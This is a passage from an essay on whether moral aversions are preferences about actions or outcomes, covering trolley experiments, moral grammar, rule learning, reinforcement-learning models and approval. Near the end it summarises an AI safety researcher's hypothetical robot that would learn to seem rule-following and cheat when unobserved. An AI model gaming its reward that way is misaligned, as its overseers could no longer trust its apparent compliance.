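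The footbridge case also differs from the switch case in that the agent uses a death as a means and touches the victim. To tell a means from a side effect, people have to work out which causes in the story the plan depends on. A quick way to do this is to imagine the victim isn't there. The footbridge plan fails without the man, and the five die, but switching tracks would still save the five if the workman weren't on the side track, and no one would be killed.

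The difference between causing and allowing can't explain the gap between the two cases, because the bystander causes a death in both. But it may explain why some people object even to the switch. Thomson later objected to it herself. In a 2008 article that Kamm discusses, she argued that a driver may steer his own trolley away from the five because he will kill somebody whichever way it goes. A bystander who does nothing only lets people die, so he may not kill one person to save them. On this view, it matters who is acting as well as what happens. Thomson also argued that a bystander who could divert the trolley towards himself may not send it towards someone else, since a person who wants to do a good deed should make the sacrifice himself. Kamm disagrees with her about the bystander.

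In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) suspected that people were responding to personal force rather than to physical contact. Personal force is present when the agent's own muscles supply the force that hits the victim. Shoving someone with a pole involves personal force without contact. Dropping someone through a trapdoor involves neither, because gravity makes the victim fall. Each participant read one of four versions of the footbridge case, in which the agent used his hands, a pole, a trapdoor switch beside the victim or a trapdoor switch some distance away. Participants rated using the pole about as bad as using his hands, and using the nearby switch about the same as using the distant one. They rated the pole clearly worse than the nearby switch, so personal force made a difference, while contact and distance apparently didn't.

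In their next experiment, the agent has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will save the five, and a man is in his way. In one version he runs into the man and knocks him to his death. In the other he pushes the man out of the way, which also kills him. People rated the push as less acceptable than the collision, although both involve bodily force and have the same result. Greene and colleagues classed the push as a means because the agent has to push the man to carry out his plan. They acknowledge that even in this version he needs the man to move but doesn't strictly need him to die.

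They then reanalysed the ratings that Cushman and colleagues had collected for 19 harmful actions:

| Average rating (4 = permissible) | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |

Personal force made an action look worse only when the harm was a means to an end. Using someone as a means lowered the ratings even without personal force, but much more with it.

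Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated these experiments in 45 countries in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. They found that personal force lowered the ratings in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. The evidence that personal force matters more when the harm is a means was strong in the Western group and inconclusive in the Eastern group. In the Southern group, the evidence depended on which participants they counted. They recruited 27,502 people, but their main analysis left out 81% of them, often because those people already knew about trolley problems.

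The proxy view can account for all these features if each is a sign that things will go badly. For instance, people might doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley. Greene and colleagues therefore asked participants what they thought would happen in real life. Those who expected worse results than the story described rated the action as less acceptable, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. The adjustment isn't perfect, because people may have invented pessimistic predictions to justify a dislike they already had.

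It is also unclear why people would use muscular force as a proxy for danger. Guns kill more reliably than shoves, but firing a gun involves no personal force by the researchers' definition. Perhaps people learn to dislike shoving because they see it hurt someone in childhood, before they have experience of guns. This would explain where the dislike came from, but people would still dislike a particular way of acting.

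### An inborn moral grammar

People can respond to these features without being able to name them. Cushman and colleagues asked participants to explain why they had rated the two stories in a pair differently. Participants gave an adequate reason 81% of the time when the stories differed in whether harm was caused or allowed, 60% when they differed in physical contact, and only 32% when they differed in whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Some participants said they must have clicked the wrong button, and others denied that the stories differed morally.

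This is a problem for anyone who thinks that people consciously apply a simple rule from childhood. It also means that philosophers' first-person accounts of the attitude are incomplete. Ross's promise-keeper knows that he is keeping his promise because he made it, but many people who condemn the push on the footbridge can't say why they think it is wrong.

Language offers a model for knowledge of this kind. English speakers can tell that a new sentence is ungrammatical, often without knowing which rule it breaks. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language from it alone, so they must be born with part of it. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, developed the same argument for morality in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), following a suggestion by the philosopher John Rawls. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*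 (2008), Hauser, Young and Cushman likewise argue that all humans have a moral faculty that judges actions by their causes and consequences.

In Mikhail's account, the mind first turns a story into a structured description. It works out the order of events, what caused what, which events harmed someone, and which events were the agent's goal, a means to it or a side effect. Then it applies rules to the description. One rule forbids harming people on purpose, much as criminal law forbids battery and murder. Another is the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm that someone foresees but doesn't intend, if it comes with a greater good. Any action that no rule forbids is permitted. Pushing the man breaks the rule against deliberate harm, but throwing the switch doesn't, because the workman's death is a side effect.

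If Mikhail is right, people condemn harming someone because of how the action is structured, without needing to predict whether such harm usually turns out badly. Consequences still matter, since the doctrine of double effect requires a greater good. However, saving five people can justify a death caused as a side effect but not one used as the means of saving them.

There is some evidence for a shared system. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put a series of dilemmas to a large online sample and found that the answers fitted double effect, with little variation by gender, age, education or religion. But a common pattern need not be inborn. Every society has rules about violence, so children everywhere could learn similar ones. Jiang and Harvey make a related criticism of Awad and colleagues, noting that they had no supporting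 evidence for their inference that basic cognitive processes produce the similar ordering of dilemmas across countries.

Personal force is another difficulty for moral grammar. A legal code might well distinguish between means and side effects, but it would be unlikely to distinguish between pushing someone to their death with a pole and dropping them through a trapdoor. Greene and colleagues think people's judgements are tied to how the brain plans bodily movements, which is hard to reconcile with some versions of moral grammar.

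Greene and colleagues also failed to repeat one of the main results in the grammar's favour. In the cases it tested, a side track loops back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only if something on the loop stops it. In one version, a man's body stops the trolley. In the other, a heavy weight behind him stops it, and his death is a side effect. Mikhail and Hauser had found that people judged diverting the trolley more harshly in the first version, but Greene and colleagues found no difference. They suspect the earlier wording caused the result, because it described the man himself as a "heavy object".

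### Learning rules from examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols agrees with Mikhail that people have rules about actions, but thinks people learn these rules. His earlier paper with Mallon, *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (2006), used versions of the switch and footbridge cases with little emotional force, in which teacups were at risk instead of people. Participants still judged the two cases differently. This suggests that horror at a violent death is not the only reason for the difference, and that people were also checking whether somebody had broken a rule.

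May (2023) explains in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* that Nichols thinks children learn rules mostly because their parents tell them what the rules are. Parents don't wait for a child to discover the rule against incest through a series of bad experiences. However, they rarely spell out what a rule covers. A child who hears "don't break promises" could take it to mean "don't break your promises" or "make sure that as few people as possible break promises".

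Nichols argues that children choose sensibly between such readings by using the size principle from statistics. May illustrates the principle with a friend who rolls an unknown die 12 times and always gets a number below 6. The die could have six sides or ten, but a ten-sided die would probably have landed on a higher number by now. A roll below 6 has a probability of 5/6 with the six-sided die and 5/10 with the ten-sided one. If both dice were equally likely at the start, the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided one after 12 such rolls.

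The same reasoning works for harm. Suppose that a boy is trying to work out whether his family's rule is narrow and forbids only causing harm, or wide and also forbids failing to prevent it. Under the wide rule, half of all violations are harmful acts and the other half are failures to help. He hears about violations picked at random, and every one is a harmful act. If the rule is narrow, this was bound to happen. If it is wide, each example had only a 1/2 chance of being an act. Therefore

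odds that the rule is narrow after n examples = starting odds × 2ⁿ

| Examples, all of them harmful acts | Chance of the narrow rule, starting at 50% | Chance of the narrow rule, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 18% |
| 3 | 89% | 47% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% |

Even a boy who strongly suspects at first that the rule is wide will probably change his mind after five examples. But if his mother then scolds him for watching his sister fall off a wall without warning her, he can rule out the narrow reading.

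The calculation depends on the examples being a fair sample. Parents might hold the wide rule but mostly mention harmful acts, because a punch is easier to notice than a failure to help. If nine out of ten of their examples would be acts even under the wide rule, five acts in a row would raise the chance of the narrow rule only from 50% to 63%. A child who didn't allow for this would end up with a narrower rule than the parents meant to teach.

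In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues tested whether people learn rules in this way. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged whether new cases also broke it. When every example showed someone actively causing a result, participants applied the rule to similar acts but not to failures to prevent the same result. They learned that the rule also covered omissions only when the examples included omissions.

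A single example of someone causing the result was enough for participants to infer the narrow rule. In the calculation above, one example takes an undecided learner only to 67%, so the participants had probably expected a narrow rule from the start. Someone who starts out 90% sure that a new rule is narrow will be 95% sure after one example. Believers in an inborn grammar can say that people are born with this expectation. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) suggests that people could have learned it instead. Most rules people know are about what they do, so they reasonably expect a new rule to be the same.

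Nichols extends the idea to means and side effects. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a child who hears only about intended harm should infer a rule that covers only intended harm. This would explain the footbridge and switch cases without an inborn doctrine of double effect. But the learner needs the concepts of intention and cause before he can compare the rules, and the theory doesn't explain how he gets them. The experiments also show only that adults can learn a rule this way, not that children do.

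May adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so the theory has to explain how people learn wide rules as well as narrow ones. He also doubts that people learn rules through instruction alone. Parents who forbid lying rarely list the exceptions, and children may learn that white lies are acceptable by noticing that nobody minds them.

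Nichols's theory challenges the idea that a rule is a saved calculation. The boy who learns not to cause harm worked out what the rule was without working out that causing harm leads to bad outcomes. His parents, or earlier generations, may have had outcomes in mind, and Nichols thinks that rules about actions are good for achieving common goals. But the boy doesn't have to think about any of this when he follows the rule.

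*Learning social rules* objects that generalising cautiously from examples makes sense for arbitrary rules but is a poor way to treat morality. A moral rule should have a purpose, and someone who asks what that purpose is can close loopholes and drop distinctions that don't serve it. This is a good argument for thinking about the rules one has learned, but the paper also concedes that people can learn a rule without thinking about its purpose.

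### Whether a stored rule is a preference

Even if all this evidence is right, people might not value actions in themselves. The experiments are about judgements, and someone can know that an action breaks a rule without caring. The comparison with grammar strengthens this objection, because many English speakers recognise a double negative as non-standard and happily use it anyway. Nichols and Mallon found that people distinguish between whether an action breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered. This fits Ross's view that one duty can outweigh another, but it also means that a stored rule doesn't settle a person's overall judgement, let alone what they want.

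A commenter on *Deontology for Consequentialists* gives the proxy view's version of this objection, that deontologists mistake "cached rules that seem to work most of the time" for basic principles. Another commenter adds that breaking a childhood rule feels bad, and that people take the feeling as proof that the act is wrong. This commenter helps people get rid of such feelings and reports that they then behave more flexibly, though this is only one person's experience with people who wanted to change.

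The best reply is that people don't need a further reason to follow a rule. In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols argues that having a basic kind of rule in mind brings some motivation to follow it, because humans are built to follow rules in general. If so, a child who learns "don't hit" also acquires some reluctance to hit, even if he doesn't care what hitting leads to. Cushman has proposed instead that the reluctance arises because an action takes on the value of its past results.

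*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) provides some support for Nichols. It found that 55–70% of participants obeyed an arbitrary and costly rule even though they were alone and breaking it hurt nobody. The participants had first encountered the rule that day, so it can't be a summary of their experience of what happens when people break it. They could still have obeyed it out of a broader habit of following rules, based on the fact that rules usually have a point.

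The reply shows how a rule could motivate someone without a preference about outcomes, but the motive might be respect for rules in general. A man who avoids killing only because there is a rule against it might lose his reluctance if an authority abolished the rule. Most people don't seem to think about killing or stealing in this way. May notes that they tend to regard stealing as wrong even if an authority allows it, but think a school could reasonably let its pupils wear pyjamas. Still, a person could sincerely judge that stealing is wrong even when it is allowed, and steal anyway. If someone who makes this judgement is also reluctant to steal when he has permission and knows that nobody will lose by it, it is much harder to say that he has only a stored rule.

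## How a preference for an outcome can become a preference for an action

Suppose a man hates taking other people's things because it used to get him into trouble, and he still hates it when he has permission and nobody will lose by it. His aversion began as a way of avoiding an outcome, but it now seems to be an aversion to the act. If many moral preferences developed like this, the two sides of the dispute have been describing different stages of the same process. Philosophers suggested something like this long before psychologists drew a possible explanation for it from research on learning in animals and machines.

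### Means that become ends

The philosopher John Stuart Mill believed that happiness is the only thing people desire for its own sake, so he had to explain why some people seem to want to be virtuous whatever it brings them. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he argues that people first want virtue only because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and then come to want it for itself by association. He compares virtue to money. Coins are no more desirable in themselves than shiny pebbles, and people want them at first for what they can buy. But some people want to own money more than they want to spend it, and keep wanting more after they have lost interest in what it could buy.

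Mill thought that people should love virtue for its own sake, even when it does no good, because the world is happier if they do. He still held that people desire only happiness, arguing that virtue becomes part of happiness for anyone who loves it. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), called this a "naked and glaring contradiction", because a miser who wants money for itself wants something besides pleasure. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) describes a reading of Mill that avoids the contradiction, but only if his statement that people desire virtue as an end isn't taken entirely literally.

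Mill wrote that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because they enjoy having it or are pained by lacking it. But someone who acts well only to avoid that pain differs from someone who cares about the action itself. Imagine a woman who never lies and is offered a pill that would stop her feeling guilty if she did. The pill would solve her problem if she tells the truth only to avoid guilt. It wouldn't if she cares about not lying, and the idea of taking it might alarm her.

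In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), Gordon Allport argued that adult motives of every kind grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them. One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a rich banker. Another is a craftsman who can't bring himself to do a shoddy job, although he no longer needs the praise and careful work may be costing him money. Allport called the remaining bond between the old motive and the new one "historical, not functional".

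These familiar stories don't prove much, because the banker may just miss the excitement, which he could have enjoyed from his first voyage. Allport's evidence from animals is better, because the experimenters had removed the original reason for the behavior. Rats that had learned a habit to get food often kept it up when they were full. Another researcher painted rats' ears with a solution that made the rats scratch and clean themselves. A month after the experiment began, they were still doing so far more than other rats, though no irritation was visible under a microscope.

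### How an action acquires a value

Allport collected cases of means becoming ends but had no precise account of how this happens. Reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward and punishment, provides one. Researchers distinguish two ways of choosing what to do. A model-based learner learns what causes what and picks the action with the best predicted results. A model-free learner stores a number for each action, summarizing how well that action has gone in the past, and picks the action with the highest number. It keeps no record of why the action went well or badly.

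To update the number, the learner compares it with what has just happened:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value of the action and r is how good or bad the latest result was. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far one result can move the stored value. Take a girl who tells five lies, each of which ends badly, with a result of −10. If her learning rate is 0.2 and she starts out with no feelings about lying, the stored value changes like this:

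| Lie | Stored value before | Result minus stored value | Stored value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −10.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −8.0 | −3.6 |
| 3 | −3.6 | −6.4 | −4.9 |
| 4 | −4.9 | −5.1 | −5.9 |
| 5 | −5.9 | −4.1 | −6.7 |

Each lie moves the value less than the one before, because the bad result is less of a surprise. After many more lies, the value would settle at about −10.

Values can also pass backwards from one action to an earlier one. If a boy raises his fist, hits his brother and is scolded, hitting acquires a negative value from the scolding, and raising his fist then acquires one from hitting. Experiments on monkeys provide evidence of this sort of learning in the brain. At first, certain neurons that release dopamine fired when the monkeys received juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead.

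Suppose the girl has grown up, and a friend asks her to tell a small lie to keep a birthday party secret. The lie will hurt nobody, and the person she lies to will be pleased afterwards. If she chooses in a model-based way, her aversion to this lie disappears as soon as she understands the situation. If she chooses in a model-free way, she relies only on the stored value of lying, which is −6.7, and refuses. She therefore never finds out how the lie would have gone, and the value stays at −6.7. If she did tell some harmless lies, each with a result of 0, the value would rise to −2.2 after five and −0.7 after ten.

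The formula shows how a preference for an action could persist after the action stops serving its original purpose, but it explains why people keep avoiding an action better than why they keep doing one. Someone who avoids an action never experiences results that could change the value they have stored for it. Allport's craftsman, however, does careful work every day. If he got nothing for it, its stored value should fall towards zero, just as the girl's aversion would if she kept telling harmless lies. So he must be getting something that keeps the value up, such as pride.

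Even an avoided action can sometimes lose its bad value. These models usually assume that people choose partly at random, so the woman will occasionally tell a lie despite its low value and learn from the result. She might also learn from lies she only imagines. The psychologist Molly Crockett points out in *Models of morality* (2013) that learning algorithms called Dyna use a model of the world to run hypothetical trials, then update the stored values as if the trials had been real. If people do this often and well, imagined trials alone should make a value fade once it is no longer useful. A stored value can therefore explain a lasting refusal to tell harmless lies only if imagined trials are too rare or too unconvincing to undo what people learned from real ones.

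### Taking away the reward

Psychologists use a devaluation test to tell the two kinds of learning apart in animals. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods, so that it came to dislike that food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced pellets. Rats that disliked the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats that disliked the free ones.

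The lever produced nothing in the final stage, so the rats had no pellets to learn from. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a model-free rat could have pressed, found the pellet disgusting and lowered the value it stored for pressing. The rats must instead have pressed less because they remembered which food the lever had produced and no longer wanted it. Their choices were therefore at least partly model-based.

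Adams then found that much longer training changed the result. After 100 rewarded presses, rats still pressed less once they had stopped liking the food, but after 500 they pressed about as much as before. Brain damage can have a similar effect. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, cites an experiment in which rats that were no longer hungry kept pressing for food if they had a brain lesion that stopped model-based learning from guiding them.

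This result has been much harder to produce in people. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits by overtraining. In two of them, people learned to avoid something unpleasant, which makes these the closest of the five to learning not to lie or steal. Two others were attempts to replicate the only published experiment to show that longer training made people's habits less flexible. Participants adjusted about equally well when the outcome lost its value, however long they had practised.

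The standard demonstration in rats has no reliable counterpart in people, which is a problem for explaining moral aversions as stored values. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because a few days of pressing buttons in a laboratory is far less training than a childhood of scoldings, and adults in an experiment usually know that the experimenter has changed the rules and are looking out for the change. But the failures to reproduce it in people suggest that they are good at dropping a learned action when they see that it has become pointless, so it is risky to assume that someone who has avoided lying for years must be doing it out of habit.

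### From levers to footbridges

In 2013, Fiery Cushman, who had earlier studied means, side effects and physical contact in dilemmas, proposed that moral judgements draw on both kinds of learning. Applied to the footbridge, the theory goes like this:

1. A child pushes other children, or watches one child push another, and tears and scoldings follow. Pushing a person acquires a negative value.
2. Years later, the child has grown up and reads about the runaway trolley. Model-based evaluation compares five deaths with one and favours pushing the man.
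3. Model-free evaluation ignores the five. It retrieves the stored value of pushing a person, which is bad.
4. The two evaluations conflict, and in many people the stored value wins.

In the switch case there is little conflict, because throwing a switch doesn't usually hurt anyone. The value belongs to an action in a particular context, so a person can dislike swinging a hammer at a shin but not mind swinging one at a nail. People have never done most of the things they condemn, but Cushman proposes that they can also acquire values by watching others, including in films, or by being told what happens. Ayars notes that the evidence for model-free learning by observation is tentative, and that the brain signals involved seem weaker than when people act for themselves.

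The same idea may explain why people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. The parts of the brain that seem to do model-free learning mostly attach values to doing something in a given situation, rather than to doing nothing, which is always an option. A child scolded for kicking the dog learns to attach a negative value to kicking, not to the many ways of leaving the dog alone. To condemn someone for withholding an antidote, people have to work out what would have happened if he had handed it over, which requires a model.

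Cushman could also cite experiments in which people were averse to pretend violence that they knew was harmless, as we would expect if they had stored a negative value for violent actions.

Crockett proposed a similar theory the same year but added a third influence on choice, the fixed reflexes to approach good things and shrink from bad ones that psychologists call Pavlovian. She compares the three influences to experts who each vote for an action. The Pavlovian vote is for doing nothing when people expect screams and blood, and pushing a man brings these to mind more readily than operating a trapdoor does.

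Crockett uses the Pavlovian system to explain why people treat a death that serves as a means differently from a death that is a side effect. When people think through the results of an action, they tend to stop when they reach something horrible, so they give less weight to it and to whatever comes after it. Suppose that each life counts as 1 and that everything from the horrible event onwards loses half its weight. In the switch case, saving the five does not depend on the workman's death, so only his death is discounted:

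5 − (½ × 1) = 4.5

In the trapdoor case, the five survive because the man dies, so their survival comes after the horrible event and is discounted along with it:

½ × (5 − 1) = 2

The trapdoor therefore looks less than half as good, even though the numbers of deaths and survivors are the same. If Crockett is right, part of what looks like a preference about actions isn't one. The person in the example cares only about how many people live, but she miscounts them because she finds it too painful to think about what happens after a death.

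Some evidence from neuroscience supports these accounts. People with damage to the middle of the prefrontal cortex, where model-based and model-free values may be combined, are more willing to push the man. Drugs that boost serotonin, which Crockett links to the Pavlovian response, make people less willing to harm one person to save others. Stress seems to shift people from model-based to model-free choice, and also makes them more likely to reject the sacrifice. However, an older theory in which emotion competes with reasoning could also explain most of these results. The results are evidence that different processes are involved, but not that one of them stores the values of past actions.

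### Learning from moral choices

A more direct approach is to watch people learn. Researchers usually do this with a two-step task, in which each choice normally leads to one situation but occasionally, by chance, to another. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) explains the logic with a story. You tell a friend that her outfit is out of style. Before she can answer, she gets an unpleasant text message, and when she looks up she is upset. A model-free learner becomes less inclined to be honest because honesty came before a bad result, whereas a model-based learner attributes the bad result to the text message.

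Lockwood and colleagues used this kind of task in 2020 to study how people learn to avoid giving electric shocks. They found that people relied more on model-free learning to avoid shocking a stranger than to avoid shocking themselves. This fits the idea that people learn moral aversions largely by storing values for actions. However, Tahmasebi and colleagues object that the choices in such tasks don't resemble moral decisions. For instance, people may have to choose between symbols on a screen, and they have no rule against choosing a symbol.

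Tahmasebi and colleagues therefore built the task around a dilemma. A runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens reaches a junction. The left track leads to a city's reservoir, where an explosion would give about 100 people a disease that kills around 2% of its victims. The authorities have closed the right track, where the wagon would probably kill a colleague who is doing repairs. Sending the wagon left obeys the rules but puts more lives at risk. In 30% of cases, a faulty computer sends the wagon down the track the participant didn't choose. On either track, the wagon may do no harm.

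Each of the 130 participants made this choice 125 times. The researchers looked at how often people repeated their previous choice:

| How the wagon travelled last time | Repeated the choice after a good result | Repeated it after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| The way the participant sent it | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| The opposite way, because of the fault | 88.6% | 88.7% |

A purely model-free learner would repeat a choice more often after a good result, whether or not there was a fault. After a fault, a purely model-based learner would repeat the choice less often if the result was good, because a good result on the track she didn't choose is a reason to choose that track next time. In the experiment, the result after a fault made no difference to whether people repeated their choice, as one would expect if the two kinds of learning had cancelled each other out. Tahmasebi and colleagues found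 statistically significant signs of both kinds, and when they fitted a mathematical model to each person's choices, model-based learning had an average weight of 45%.

A good result multiplied the odds of repeating a choice by only 1.08, and participants repeated their choices nearly nine times in ten regardless of the outcome. Most seem to have had a settled opinion about what to do with the wagon, which the experiment doesn't explain. Tahmasebi and colleagues believe that participants were learning whether to trust following rules or weighing costs and benefits, because an earlier study by Maier and colleagues found that this kind of learning carries over to different dilemmas. They acknowledge that some participants may have learned something more specific, such as which key to press. If people do attach values to strategies, the theory becomes more plausible for morality, because following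 rules could acquire a value of its own and make someone reluctant to break a rule she has never broken before.

The model also shows how a stored value could be traded off against other things. It takes a weighted average of the two kinds of value:

total value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

If w is 45% and telling the truth has a value of zero, the woman whose stored value for lying is −6.7 will usually refuse to tell a harmless lie unless it would do more than about 8 units of good. She would behave much like Ross's promise-keeper, who won't break a promise for a tiny gain but will for a large one. If w were 25%, the lie would have to do more than 20 units of good. In the experiment, about a quarter of participants had a w below 25%, and a tenth had one above 75%.

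### Aversions that nobody moralises

The psychologist Alisabeth Ayars accepts that people acquire aversions in this way but doubts that the process explains why they think an action is wrong. In her example, Sam has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber bursts in and threatens to shoot the customers. Going to cafés now has a very negative stored value, and Sam may never go again. But he doesn't think that going to cafés is immoral, or look down on people who do. The people who fired fake guns in the pretend-harm experiments presumably didn't think they were doing wrong either, even though they hated doing it.

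Ayars concludes that something else must turn an aversion into a moral judgement, probably recognising that the action breaks a rule. She suggests a hybrid theory in which people condemn pushing the man because they recognise that it is forbidden and also feel a learned aversion to it. This is plausible and fits Nichols's evidence that people learn rules about actions. But much of the appeal of Cushman's theory was that it explained judgements without assuming that people know complicated moral rules, and the hybrid theory loses that advantage.

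The objection is weaker against the idea that people prefer not to do certain things. Sam's case shows that a person can have a strong aversion to an action, keep it when he knows the action is safe, and never form a moral opinion about it. This is a problem for a theory of moral judgement, but we should expect it under a theory of what people want, since people's motives can differ from their moral opinions.

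Ayars's complaint about missing evidence applies to both. If people dislike pushing because of how pushing has turned out for them, those with different experiences should dislike it to different degrees. Boys get into more physical fights than girls and spend more time with violent games and television. Yet in an online study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to accept footbridge-style sacrifices, though Ayars would have expected this experience to make them less willing. She also notes that poorer people see much more violence than richer people but give similar answers, and that children as young as three condemn the push.

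One reply is that people may need very little experience to acquire the aversion, and almost everyone gets that much. The learning rule partly supports this. With a learning rate of 0.2, a child who has had 20 bad experiences of pushing ends up with a stored value of −9.9, and one who has had 200 ends up at −10. But the rule also implies that the average result should matter a lot. If half of a boy's shoves lead to a scolding worth −10 and the other half get him a toy worth +5, the stored value should hover around −2.5. Boys who often get what they want by pushing should therefore grow into men who don't much mind pushing the man off the footbridge. Asking people how their own shoves turned out would test this better than comparing men with women, which is crude because they differ in many other ways.

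Ayars also relies on an estimate that about 90% of people condemn the push. The much larger survey by Awad and colleagues found that only about half do, with considerable differences between countries. A learning theory therefore has more variation to explain than she assumed, though the survey doesn't show that experience of pushing explains it.

Cushman used the theory to make a novel prediction, that pushing a man off the bridge with one's buttocks should seem less bad than using one's hands, because it is a less typical way to hurt people. Ayars replies that people might judge it less harshly because it is funny. She points instead to Greene and colleagues' finding that people judged pushing the man with a long pole as harshly as using bare hands, though a pole is also an unusual weapon. A defender of the theory could say that the stored value belongs to pushing people in general, with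 or without a pole. But if researchers can decide how broadly to describe the action after seeing the data, the theory can fit any result.

Her remaining objection concerns means and side effects. On Cushman's account, a plan to use the man as a brake includes the step "harm a person", which has gone badly before. The plan in the switch case includes only "divert the trolley", which hasn't. Ayars points out that everyone who reads the switch case knows that the workman will die. Cushman therefore has to explain why harming someone on purpose should have a worse history than knowingly harming them as a side effect, since the victim is hurt either way. Adults do excuse some foreseen but unintended harms, but only if the harm was unavoidable and served something more important, and children are rarely in that position. A child who pulls a toy from a crowded shelf, knowing that everything else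 will fall and break, can expect to be scolded.

Perhaps people store values only for the goals they adopt and not for the side effects they foresee. Cushman and Morris found in 2015 that people can attach a model-free value to an abstract goal, such as reaching a blue screen in a game. But the players also foresaw everything they aimed at, so the experiment can't show whether people store values only for goals. Crockett's account avoids the problem, as Ayars acknowledges, because it doesn't depend on intended harm having a worse history.

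### Intuitions that look ahead

All of this assumes that a quick, strong reaction against an action comes from past experience. The philosopher Peter Railton argues in *Moral Learning* (2017) that intuition predicts results much better than this assumption allows.

Part of his evidence comes from rats in mazes. When a rat that has explored a maze comes to a fork, activity in its mental map runs ahead down each path in turn before it chooses. If it goes down one arm and doesn't hear the click of the food tray opening, activity in the map can spread down the other arm, and the rat turns round. When the rat rests, its brain replays routes through the maze, including some in directions it has never travelled, and puts together short cuts it has never taken. A creature that only stored values for its past actions couldn't do any of this.

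People also learn a great deal about causes and other people's motives that they can't put into words. Infants between 12 and 18 months old can tell whether an adult is unable or unwilling to do something, and can work out what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. Some well-known errors in reasoning about probability shrink or disappear when people can learn from experience instead of answering a word problem. Railton thinks moral intuitions draw on the same sort of unspoken models.

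If he is right, a person who recoils from pushing the man might be responding to a fast and fairly sophisticated prediction. She may sense, without being able to explain it, that someone who could do such a thing would be dangerous to have around, or that plans like this tend to go wrong. Her reaction would then be about outcomes, and the fact that it is immediate and hard to justify would not be evidence against this.

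Railton's evidence makes it unsafe to infer a stored value from a gut feeling, but it doesn't show that stored values are unimportant. He notes that rats simulate the paths ahead before they are overtrained, and overtraining is also what made Adams's rats stop caring about the food. A person could easily have some intuitions that come from predictions and others that come from stored values. We can tell them apart by changing what the person expects. An unspoken prediction of harm should weaken once she is convinced that no harm will follow, while a stored value should stay much the same until she acts and sees the result. In practice, it is hard to know whether someone is convinced or just going along with the story.

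### Approval

The learning rule does not specify what makes a result good or bad. For most moral rules, other people's reactions probably matter at least as much as any harm. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that approval and disapproval work as reward and punishment, and that this helps pass norms from one generation to the next. A child can learn to hate lying in a family where lies do no harm but always cause an argument.

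Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, believes that the human brain has an inborn source of reward, which he calls Approval Reward. He describes it in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), an essay mainly about AI. Approval Reward makes people feel good when someone they are paying attention to is pleased with them, and bad when that person is displeased. It also works when they only imagine the reaction, so people take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching.

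Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they see it follow the rules. He expects that such a robot would learn to want to be seen following the rules, and would cheat whenever it could get away with it. He thinks people are different because their own brains respond to their thoughts, so they can't hide a plan to cheat as the robot could.

In reply to a reader, Byrnes explained why evolution would produce people who value good behaviour in itself. People plan badly, especially when they are young, so they are more likely to get the benefits of fitting in if they want to fit in for its own sake. A perfect planner wouldn't need this desire, since it could work out when behaving well would win it allies and do so only then. People with the desire will sometimes fit in when it is useless, but they lose less that way than they would by failing to fit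 in whenever they didn't think of it or couldn't be bothered. Similarly, he thinks most people who save up for a car keep going because of the pride they feel today, even though they seem to be putting up with something unpleasant for a reward in three months.

This fills a gap in the account of stored values. If imagined disapproval makes even a harmless lie feel bad, the result of that lie is, say, −4 rather than 0. The stored value will then settle around −4 instead of fading, however many harmless lies the woman tells. The idea would also explain Allport's craftsman, whose pride rewards him for each careful job. However, the brain circuits Byrnes proposes are hypothetical, and he supports the idea mostly with everyday examples. Those who hold the proxy view could also say that the woman is avoiding an outcome, a pang of shame. This brings back the question about the pill that removes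 guilt. Byrnes would presumably answer that most people wouldn't want to take it, because they also care about being the kind of person their friends admire.

### Whether a stored value counts as a preference

Someone with a stored value of −6.7 for lying will refuse to lie even when no harm can follow, and will give up some benefit to avoid lying. By these measures, the preference is terminal. A defender of the proxy view can reply that the number is an outdated estimate of how lies turn out. On this view, the person is like someone using an old map to find a street, who doesn't prefer the old street plan and would be glad of a new map.

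The comparison is only partly fair. A map shows which city it covers, so its owner can check it. The stored value includes no record of what went wrong after the lies, whether a friend cried or slapped her, so the woman has nothing to compare with the present case. The value is an estimate of results only in the sense that results produced it, and the origin of a preference doesn't settle what purpose it serves now.

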